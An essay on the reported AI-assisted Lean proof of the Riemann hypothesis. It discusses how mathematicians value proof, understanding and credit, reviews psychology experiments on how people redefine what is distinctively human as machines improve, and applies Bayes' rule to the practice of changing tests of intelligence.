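On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is, in effect, that the number of primes below n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of n. Below a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is 130, and the square root of a million is 1,000. The October result had allowed far larger differences, up to roughly n^(7/8), but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought that result already had most of the consequences for number theory.

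Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been formally proven not to accept a false proof.

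Nobody had read the whole proof, which would take about 590 days at one line a second for eight hours a day. Alpöge released no English version, saying it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### How far off a proof had seemed

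In August, after Claude had made progress on a related question about primes, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the projected date of a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters really expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, since many don't keep their numbers up to date, but nowhere near as early as 2026. The forecast had moved at least five years closer in four months, but it was still about nine years too late.

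Claude did worse. It put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%, and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus forecasters' median date of 2035 implies about 0.9% for any 40 days if the chance is the same every day, which is above Claude's limit. Claude's question was narrower, though, because it specified how much effort went into the attempt. Its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

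*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) also gave theoretical grounds for doubt, arguing that open questions would remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. That may still be true of the Riemann hypothesis, which took an expert and Claude months of joint work, but the argument is hard to reconcile with hundreds of results from single prompts.

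P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can check quickly. Within a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the estimated chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. A theorem about primes is good evidence of what AI can do, but poor evidence of how hard P versus NP is, so a tenfold jump suggests that few traders had thought carefully about the old price.

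The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that one couldn't be sure of such things any more. When his nine-year-old son heard the news, he said he wasn't even surprised. Aaronson wondered whether only people who grew up when humans did the mathematics could be surprised. This is only one child's reaction, but it is the one Sterling expected from people who grew up after a singularity. In the same post, Aaronson recalls that his wife wanted to deal with a leak in their house. He told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected the known world to end within 18 months, and she said they should still fix the leak.

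### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. They argue that a proof is special because a reader can, in principle, go through the argument and see for herself that the theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it. With 17 million lines of code, she has to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them, and she learns no new idea.

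Human proofs can also be too long for one reader. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table of symmetries, fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But each part was understood by at least one mathematician when it was written, which nobody can say of Alpöge's code.

Calling the proof an "empty triumph" still goes too far. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out that there are hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". The proof established all of them without anyone having to understand Claude's argument. But mathematicians still lack an explanation. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who had set out the four checks a week before the announcement: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

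Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move and thinks people will remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He also says producing proofs may no longer be what limits progress in mathematics, so he expects mathematicians' work to change. Yates can therefore accept a new measure of a mathematician's worth without thinking less of the machine. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is compatible with his view too, because they deny that the code is a proper proof but don't deny that finding it took intelligence. Their response is closer to moving the goalposts than to the AI effect.

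Tao had set out a fuller version of the medallists' argument in August. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides work on an open problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, checks it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and eventually it enters the textbooks with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". Finding a proof used to lead to the later stages, since anyone who solved a hard problem usually had a new idea and could teach it. Solving a problem was therefore a proxy test, a task used as evidence of something wider that nobody can measure directly. AI can now complete the first two stages without the rest, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them.

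He wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete even if a computer had verified it. He wrote this three months before Alpöge's announcement, so he didn't invent the condition to exclude that proof. But he already knew how good machines were becoming at the first stage, and he cites a trial in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Referees passed at least one system's answer to seven of them.

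### Credit for whatever is left

Qi Guo of Renmin University of China turned the search for remaining tasks into an explicit rule. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that anyone judging a paper as human research should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The mathematician would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept, organising a theory or taking responsibility for the result.

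Let W be the work in a paper and A(t) the part of it that standard tools can do at date t. The human contribution is then

W − A(t).

As the tools improve, A(t) can only grow, so the same piece of work earns less credit each year. A mathematician who spends 2025 on a long calculation may find, by the time she submits it, that a chatbot can do it in an afternoon. Under this rule, her calculation then earns no credit. If committees applied today's A(t) to work from the 1990s, they would punish people for failing to foresee the tools. The rule is fair only if t is the date when the mathematician did the work.

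Alpöge's proof shows how the subtraction might work. By his account, he thought of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Under Guo's rule, he would get credit for choosing the problem and for the initial idea. If a standard tool can one day supply the idea too, someone who does what Alpöge did will get credit for little more than choosing a well-known problem.

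This is a sensible rule for hiring people, since a university that can buy routine calculation for a few dollars should pay its staff for something else. But we can't use it to decide what matters in mathematics, because a theorem is just as true and useful once a machine can find it, and there may not always be work that machines can't do.

Guo also argues that AI is "a tool, not a mathematical person". He cites ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which leading systems scored 90–93% against a human average of about 66%. On its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, similar systems scored only 8 to 30 on a scale where people score 100. He reasonably infers that the systems adapt badly to new situations. But he sets aside the test that machines have mastered and bases his argument on the one they haven't, so the argument will hold only as long as their scores stay low.

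András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, accused his colleagues of making this kind of move. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), published four weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he wrote that most mathematicians had until now highly valued solving problems, and many had seen theory building as a means to an end. Once AI surpassed people at solving some problems, he wrote, the view began to circulate that problems are "just proxies" for developing theories, which AI is not yet good at. He warned that AI might soon become good at that too.

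Juhász admitted that he, like other mathematicians, feared for his job, but he thought many of them were confusing that fear with the aims of the subject. He compared them to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the real goal of travel was always to enjoy the journey, and to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure from AI because they value what they learn from experiments. The cancer comparison works for mathematics needed for a practical purpose, since a cure helps the patient whether or not the doctor understands it. It works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, which, as Yates says, won't instantly change many lives. If most of a theorem's value lies in what people learn from it, they don't get most of that value until they have learned it.

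### Thurston and the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than anyone could by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised De Toffoli and Duede's objection in 1979, arguing that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment.

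In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston read the controversy over the four-colour theorem as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He didn't think anyone seriously doubted the theorem. He compared the situation to beginners who get a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. He wrote that mathematicians' success depends on whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota". Even if one person could prove every theorem a field was heading towards, the theorems would be wasted if nobody else learned them. In 2026 the medallists made the same argument about theorems proved by machines.

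Early in his career, Thurston proved so many results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but people left because his papers were too hard to learn from and because they needed credit for theorems of their own. Although it didn't involve AI, this episode is the best evidence in the debate for the medallists' warning that mass-produced answers could destroy "fertile ground".

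Thurston had a personal reason to play down written proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of mathematics that ran ahead of its proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn accepted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought he had drawn attention away from reliability and the written record, and that his analysis might suit other sciences better than mathematics. Thurston's view was sincere, though. He was still writing in 2010 that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians", as *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records.

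Others restated the view in early 2026, before the year's big results. In February, Weatherall and Wolfson argued in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job. In April, Avigad (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Understanding* that "ultimately, we look to mathematics for understanding". Two days later, Bessis (2026) opened *The fall of the theorem economy* with a line from Thurston to the same effect. These statements are weaker evidence than Thurston's because the people making them could see AI's effect on mathematics coming. Bessis, a mathematician who had left academia to start a machine-learning company, wrote that he had spent months grappling with what AI was doing to the subject.

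So nobody invented the demand for understanding to belittle AI. But after 1976 the standard of proof moved in the computer's favour as mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem as proved, which is less helpful to De Toffoli and Duede. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes earlier technological challenges of this sort as shifting the standard towards that of the natural sciences, where a properly run experiment counts as well as an argument.

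### What mathematicians were rewarded for

Thurston complained about "theorem-credits" because hiring committees and prize juries didn't share his priorities. His essay is evidence that the ideal of understanding is old and that the profession didn't reward people for meeting it.

Bessis describes the unwritten rules as he knew them. Definitions earned no credit, explaining other people's work counted against you, and the best jobs went to whoever had proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis considers the definitions in one of his unpublished papers his most innovative work, but he made his name by using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. The Clay Institute likewise offered its million dollars for solutions. Juhász allows for exceptions such as Alexander Grothendieck, whom mathematicians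 honour mainly for his theories.

Mathematicians had therefore long said they valued understanding while judging one another by the theorems they proved. In 2026, after machines had begun to prove theorems too, many mathematicians proposed judging work by understanding instead. By the definition used here, that is moving the goalposts. The medallists have a good reason for it, because solving a problem stopped being a reliable sign of new insight once machines could do it. Whether that makes the change fair is a wider question, but the timing does count against them. Thurston had shown in 1994 that the old measure was doing damage, and the profession kept it for three more decades, while people still did best by it.

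Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, expect the old measure to collapse whatever mathematicians decide. They imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money. They think mathematicians should instead be recognized for teaching and explaining, which used to earn them no recognition. Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic, though he says he held these views before he took the job.

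### Whether machines can do the explaining too

Machines have already taken on much of this work as well. McBurnett lists what people did with AI in the ten days after the announcement:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, roughly a fifty-eighth of its original length.
- Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo had three AI systems write a 265-page explanation.
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had Claude draft a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust.
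- About ninety people and their AI agents checked a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

People directed all of these projects, and the explanations may not be good. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the new ideas. He also worries that it could become too smooth, because readers learn where the difficulty lies when a human author apologises for a clumsy passage or takes unusual care over a small result. Tao himself came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. But he expects AI to become considerably better at explaining, and he never claims that this stage is out of its reach. He considers the last stage, in which mathematicians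 slowly agree on the definitive form of a result, the hardest for AI to speed up.

AI proofs may be hard to read partly because they are built differently from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof relied on. By this measure, AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and they were more likely to differ from human proofs where the proofs were complex. An unfamiliar style makes a proof harder to learn from, but the proof can still contain ideas, as experts found when they unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks.

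If the standard is that people must understand, no machine can meet it for them, just as a tutor can't learn French for a student. Because this is true by definition, it can't show that people are better than machines at anything. Understanding proofs also won't support many careers if machines write the explanations, because people who want to understand a proof will then be customers for those explanations.

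A machine might also understand the proof itself. This is hard to test because, as an essay in Boston Review notes, philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. The essay mentions one account on which it means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and another on which it means being able to carry out the reasoning successfully. Teachers already have a rough test for the second kind of understanding: whether a student can use a method on a problem she hasn't seen. Within ten days of the announcement, a company called Axiom had extended Alpöge and Claude's method to a more general form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems. The result still depends on three published theorems, but if AI did most of the work of extending the method, it passed the teachers' test.

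Inventing concepts is the most likely candidate for the next human speciality. Bessis and Guo both rank it above solving given problems, and Alpöge thinks the real lesson of his proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. Unlike "understanding", this ability can be tested externally, by seeing whether mathematicians adopt a machine's definition in their own work. Anyone who believes mathematics was always about inventing concepts could say now whether seeing such a definition adopted would change their mind.

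## Experiments on why people stress what machines lack

Guo's rule would give mathematicians credit only for what standard tools can't do, and a committee would have to adopt the rule on purpose. Several psychology experiments suggest that people make a similar adjustment unintentionally when they say what is essential to being human. The usual explanation is that capable machines threaten people's sense of being special, but this explanation is harder to establish than the adjustment itself.

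### Groups that can't win on one measure

Most of these experiments start from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. They argued that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Even a trivial similarity can make strangers feel like a group. In experiments that Tajfel published in 1971, schoolboys who thought they preferred the same abstract painter gave more money to boys in their own group than to boys who supposedly preferred another.

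If a group compares badly with another, its members can compete harder or try to join the other group. They can also change the comparison, which Tajfel and Turner called social creativity. In one of their examples, Gérard Lemaine had groups of children compete to build a hut. He gave one group poorer materials, and its children began to draw attention to what they had built around the hut.

People can also keep the old measure and decide that it matters less. The theory therefore predicts that when machines catch up at logic, people will care more about something else, such as love, and less about logic. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* that competing with machines or changing sides would be little use, because robots will acquire human abilities anyway. They expect people to change the comparison instead. In their account, the trigger is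 distinctiveness threat, the discomfort people feel when their own group no longer seems clearly different from another.

### The older comparison with animals

People distinguished themselves from animals in a similar way long before they had capable machines. They used to point to language, reason and logic, the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin told Simmons (2023) in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. *Artefacts of Change* lists politics, social life, emotion and morality among the other traits philosophers have proposed, and predicts that humanlike robots will renew the search for what sets humans apart.

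In 1637 René Descartes used the same two tests to distinguish people from animals and from machines. He thought that neither could ever respond in words to whatever anyone said, or reason through every kind of situation. Now that chatbots can converse, language still distinguishes people from chimpanzees but no longer from all machines.

Jane Goodall's chimpanzees showed that toolmaking was not unique to humans, and research on ape language soon challenged another supposed human speciality. In the late 1960s, psychologists taught a chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language, and sceptics replied that real language needs grammar. This reply looks like social creativity, but sceptics could have given it without feeling threatened by Washoe, because Noam Chomsky had put grammar at the centre of linguistics ten years earlier.

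People also have motives for belittling animals that are unrelated to feeling special. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, cite an experiment in which people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when a label called them food animals, presumably because this made eating them easier to accept. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar with imaginary robots that matched humans perfectly in looks and mind. Participants who read that such robots worked in hazardous places were more willing to deny that a robot could understand being harmed, and they showed it less moral concern.

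Their participants also denied that these robots had a soul, consciousness or empathy, even though the robots were supposed to be indistinguishable from people. Nobody can test for a soul, so nothing a machine did could show that it had one. Participants often cited biology as their reason. Ladak, Wilks and three co-authors call this bias against machines for not being biological "substratism". They developed an eight-question scale to measure it in five preregistered studies with 2,129 people, summarised in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). People who scored higher felt more threatened by AI but were little or no more prejudiced against other groups, which counts against the view that machines are just another group of outsiders. The link with threat fits the theory better, though people may find machines more threatening because they already look down on them.

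### The Santoro-Monin result

Monin and Erik Santoro, then a doctoral student at Stanford, began their work after noticing that people discussing AlphaGo kept bringing up what AI couldn't do yet. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants.

They first drew up a list of 20 human traits and asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. The participants rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" traits: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. The gap was large for ten "distinctive" traits: having culture, beliefs, desires, a sense of humour, a personality and relationships, being moral or spiritual, and feeling happiness or love.

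In the main Santoro-Monin experiment, about 800 other people read one of two articles. One was called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other described the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. People who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings than people who had read about trees.

Further studies tested other explanations, including that describing any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect, and that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing raised the ratings.

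Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to rate the traits humans share with AI as less essential to being human, but they did not. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wrote that participants "only boosted" the traits they thought AI lacked. Participants rated logic and language as essential as before. This is evidence against Tesler's claim that people stop counting an ability as essential to being human once an animal or a machine has it.

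An experiment with 800 people, split into two groups of 400, could have missed a small fall. With groups that size, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but would usually miss a difference of 0.1. Still, nothing like the wholesale dismissal Tesler described took place.

The question was about what is essential to being human, and a trait can be essential without being unique to humans, as breathing is. A participant could consistently accept that machines use logic and still think that a person without any would be missing something basic. Simmons describes the result as "moving the goalposts", but nobody in these experiments set or replaced a test for machines.

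The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT came out. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing as news about AI increased. In the SPSP article, he and Santoro were less sure, and asked whether people who now use AI tools every day still feel threatened by them. No direct replication seems to have appeared since. Participants also gave their ratings shortly after reading a short text, so the experiments can't show whether any change in their view of human nature lasted.

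Researchers who repeated the study today would have to ask the first question again, because some of the traits may no longer count as distinctive. Many people now describe chatbots as having a personality, and some find them funny. If the raters agreed, social identity theory would make a more specific prediction than it could in 2022. Reading about AI should no longer make a sense of humour seem more essential, but it should still make love or spirituality seem more essential.

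### Whether people devalue what machines can do

Earlier experiments also found that people stress what machines lack. *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) first found that an AI's defeat of a human Go champion made people less sure of human rationality and refinement. In three further studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to call traits such as emotional responsiveness uniquely human, or to rate humans above machines on them. Those answers could simply be true. The fourth study is closer to the theory because it measured what people value. People who thought humans had lost their distinctiveness in one area placed more value on the others.

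Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that people devalued what machines can do. In their first experiment, some of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had scored highly on agency, the capacity to think and act. Others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little agency, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the ChatGPT group, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 in the Roomba group. In a second experiment with 350 people, the averages were 4.85 in the ChatGPT group and 5.27 in the Roomba group.

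The scale makes these results hard to compare with Santoro and Monin's. Someone who decides that planning is essential to a good robot, but still thinks it just as essential to a person, should give an answer closer to the middle. The score can therefore fall even if people think agency is as important to humans as before. All the averages also stayed on the human side of the midpoint.

Xu and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They think earlier studies found no devaluing because those studies asked about abilities machines have long had, such as calculating and detecting sounds. That describes part of Santoro and Monin's list, but the list also included language and logic, and both teams asked about communication. The wording of the scale seems a likelier cause. Xu's participants also didn't raise their ratings of emotion and desire, which is less surprising because those ratings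 were already above 6 out of 7 in both groups and had little room to rise.

The team's evidence that threat was the cause is weaker than it looks. They measured distinctiveness threat by asking people whether they agreed with three statements that robots were blurring the boundary between humans and machines. They did not ask whether this bothered people, so someone who welcomed the change could agree with all three. Differences in this score also accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in the second experiment, or 0.08 points out of 0.42.

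A third experiment, with 330 people, tried to change the threat directly. Everyone read about the same advances, but half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish agency like ours, and half that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Ratings of agency were 4.63 in the first group and 4.84 in the second. But the two texts also made different claims about what robots are, so readers who felt no discomfort and simply believed the text could have given the same ratings.

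People may also protect their view of themselves while coming to see humans in general as less distinctive. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a language model's answers. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacity to act and to feel more highly, but considered both capacities less uniquely human. A group defending its distinctiveness would be expected to consider them more uniquely human. Some of the change might come from answering the same questions twice.

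### Lower marks for machine-made art

If people want to reserve creativity for humans, we would expect them to resist crediting machines with it. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled AI-made. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, which the team took as a sign that participants were defending a threatened worldview.

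That last result also has a more ordinary explanation, which doesn't require people to feel threatened. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans can be creative has to conclude that a machine's picture isn't creative, just as someone who believes that only birds have feathers will doubt a report of a feathered lizard.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people and found that participants also rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or had helped. The penalty persisted across kinds of writing and ways of rating it, and several methods that earlier research had suggested failed to remove it. So the readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of real poets might well have rated them lower if they had known an AI wrote them.

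Perceived authenticity statistically mediated the penalty, which suggests that readers want a text to come from somebody. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* makes a similar point about pictures, where viewers look for brushstrokes and other traces of a person's effort. Art buyers likewise pay far less for a perfect forgery than for the original, even though humans made both and human distinctiveness is not at stake.

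Crediting work to AI can also change how people feel about evaluating it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. They randomly credited the same slogans to either an AI system or a human professional. People who thought the slogans came from AI found evaluating them less meaningful. This reaction does not seem to defend humankind. Participants may have felt that nobody would receive their feedback.

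### People who use AI more

Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, surveyed four samples, of 806, 886, 981 and 177 people, and found in each that people with more experience of AI felt more attached to humanity as a whole. They had expected this because contact with an outside group often strengthens loyalty to one's own. In the smallest sample, which compared 90 Easterners with 87 Westerners, the link was stronger among the Westerners.

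In the sample of 981, the link between experience of AI and attachment to humankind remained after Wang and Peng controlled for how threatening people found AI, as well as for age, gender, education and time abroad. If the threat score was accurate, fear did not account for the link. But these are correlations, and the final score in the Chinese surveys measured how strongly people identified with all humans relative to the Chinese. A person's score could therefore rise because she cared less about her country, even if her feelings about the rest of humanity stayed the same.

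Teenagers who use AI more see less difference between humans and machines. Pan, Xu and Ward, in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On average, the teenagers gave humans 8.4 out of 10 for agency and AI 4.6. For the capacity to feel, the figures were 8.7 and 2.7. For each extra point on a five-point usage scale based on Wang and Peng's, the gap was about 0.6 points narrower for agency and 0.8 for feeling. Almost all of this narrowing came from heavier users rating AI higher, and they did not rate humans lower.

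The teenagers were also asked whether things such as the wind have intentions. Those more inclined to say yes used AI more and saw a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that using AI might encourage people to attribute intentions to such things, though they acknowledge that a single survey can't show this. It seems more plausible that people who already think this way are drawn to AI, since talking to a chatbot is unlikely to change whether someone thinks the wind has intentions.

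These two studies are compatible, because a person can feel closer to humanity and still think that machines have become more like humans. But social identity theory predicts that people who notice this change will insist on the difference between humans and machines, and the heavy users in Pan's survey showed no sign of doing so.

### Machines that make other people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who saw high emotional and social ability in a machine credited it with more of a mind and then saw less humanness in other people. They were also more willing to support treating employees inconsiderately. This result fits the theory worst. The theory predicts that people will be most defensive about machines that seem to have feelings, because those are the traits people stress as human when machines get good at logic.

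Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people's view of a category shifts towards a new example that seems to belong to it. For instance, thinking about one corrupt politician lowers trust in politicians generally. A caring robot seems enough like a person to affect how people see humans, but it still seems to have less of a mind than a human does, so it lowers their view of humans.

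Some invented numbers show how this would work. Let *H* be how much mind someone sees in people, *M* how much she sees in the machine, and *w* how far the machine counts as an example of the same kind of thing. Her picture of people then becomes

(1 − w)H + wM,

which is lower than before by w(H − M). If *H* is 9, *M* is 5 and *w* is 0.1, the picture falls from 9 to 8.6. A calculator does no harm because *w* is zero. A machine that seemed to have as much mind as a person would do none either, because *H* and *M* would be equal. If Kim and McGill are right, then, the harm should be greatest while machines seem partly human, and it should fade if people ever come to see them as full equals.

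Machines with purely intellectual skills didn't produce the effect, and it reversed when a robot had powers clearly unlike ours, such as infrared and X-ray vision (Dolan, 2025, *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*). Such a robot is too strange to count as an example of a person, so people use it as a contrast, and other humans look more human beside it.

This may explain Santoro and Monin's result, since their participants read about AI when most people thought of it as clever and cold, which invites people to contrast humans with it. The research questions also differ, since a customer could tell a researcher that warmth is essential to being human and still treat a help desk worker as if she had none.

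People might also respond to AI by deciding that human minds are less remarkable than they had thought. *LLMorphism* (2026) uses its title as the name for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model, and predicts that people who hold it will see workers as easier to replace and expertise as less distinctive. The proposal has no data behind it so far. Social identity theory does little to explain a person who says "I'm just predicting the next word too," because she no longer claims to be special.

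### An explanation that needs no threat

Categories can shift just because examples become more or less common. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots gradually became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even if the researchers had warned them or offered money for staying consistent. The same shift occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer shades blue.

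Levari's participants began to count purplish dots as blue when blue dots became rare, though the shortage did not threaten them. If the category "tasks that take real intelligence" changes in the same way as "blue", it should shrink as people see machines do impressive things every hour, and an essay that would have qualified in 1990 will no longer do so. This would produce the AI effect even in people who felt secure. The category "things only humans can do" should expand instead, because people should start to count marginal examples as clear ones become rare. Small talk may be one such example, since few people would have thought of it as a great human accomplishment twenty years ago.

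Levari's account fits the Santoro-Monin result less well, because those participants read a single text rather than judging hundreds of cases. A simple contrast would explain it better. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people give more weight to a feature when it separates the things they are comparing. Trees have neither logic nor personality, so a reader who has just been thinking about trees has no reason to single out either, whereas personality stands out to someone who has just read an article on AI.

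An experiment could tell these explanations apart by including an invented species, to which no participant belongs. One group would read that machines have caught up with humans at logic. Another would read that machines have caught up at logic with a species on another planet that also has families, jokes and a religion. Control groups would read about the same two species without the machines. Everyone would then rate what is essential to being human, or to being a member of the invented species. The researchers could also vary how many machine successes people read about, and reassure some beforehand that their own lives and work are secure.

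| What the researchers vary | If threat is the cause | If the category shifts | If it is simple contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities the machines match | Ratings change mainly for humans | They change for both species | They change for both species |
| Number of machine successes | One alarming case may be enough | The change grows with the number, and reverses if successes become rare | One case is enough |
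| Reassurance | Weakens the effect | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

Researchers should also ask people directly whether they feel uneasy, separately from whether machines and humans seem alike. If more than one cause contributes, ratings would change for both species but more for humans. That is a difference between two differences, so detecting it takes a large sample. If reading about machines raised the human ratings by 0.2 standard deviations and did not change the others, the basic four-group version would need about 3,100 people, fewer than Santoro and Monin recruited for their five studies.

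## When changing the test is justified

A person may drop a test of intelligence because machines make her uneasy and still be right to drop it. Her unease explains why she looked for a fault in the test, but it has no bearing on whether the test has one. Chess and the imitation game are used as proxies for general ability, and few people care about such tasks for their own sake. Passing a proxy test is evidence of general ability only as long as machines without it would fail.

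### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact. Let G be the claim that a system is generally intelligent, and call a system narrow if G is false. Once a system has passed a test,

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) P(G) / [P(pass | G) P(G) + P(pass | narrow) P(narrow)].

Suppose we give G a probability of 0.1 before the test, and a generally intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. If narrow systems pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 0.67. If we then learn that narrow systems pass 80% of the time, the probability after a pass becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or 0.11. The machine did equally well in both cases, but in the second its pass barely raises the probability above the original 0.1.

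Bailey's *Reframing the "AI Effect"* uses this reasoning to defend people who stopped being impressed by chess. Deep Blue had shown that winning was "possible with weak AI", meaning a program built for one narrow job. Bailey also concludes that we can stop worrying about a superintelligence taking over. That doesn't follow, because finding out that a test was easy removes a reason to believe in general intelligence without giving us a reason to disbelieve in it. In the example, it left the probability at 0.11, no lower than before the machine passed.

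### Changing the number without evidence

The calculation is easy to abuse. Someone who dislikes a result of 0.67 can lower it to 0.11 by deciding, after the machine has passed, that narrow systems would pass the test 80% of the time. If her only reason is that this machine passed and can't be intelligent, she has assumed the answer to the question she was testing.

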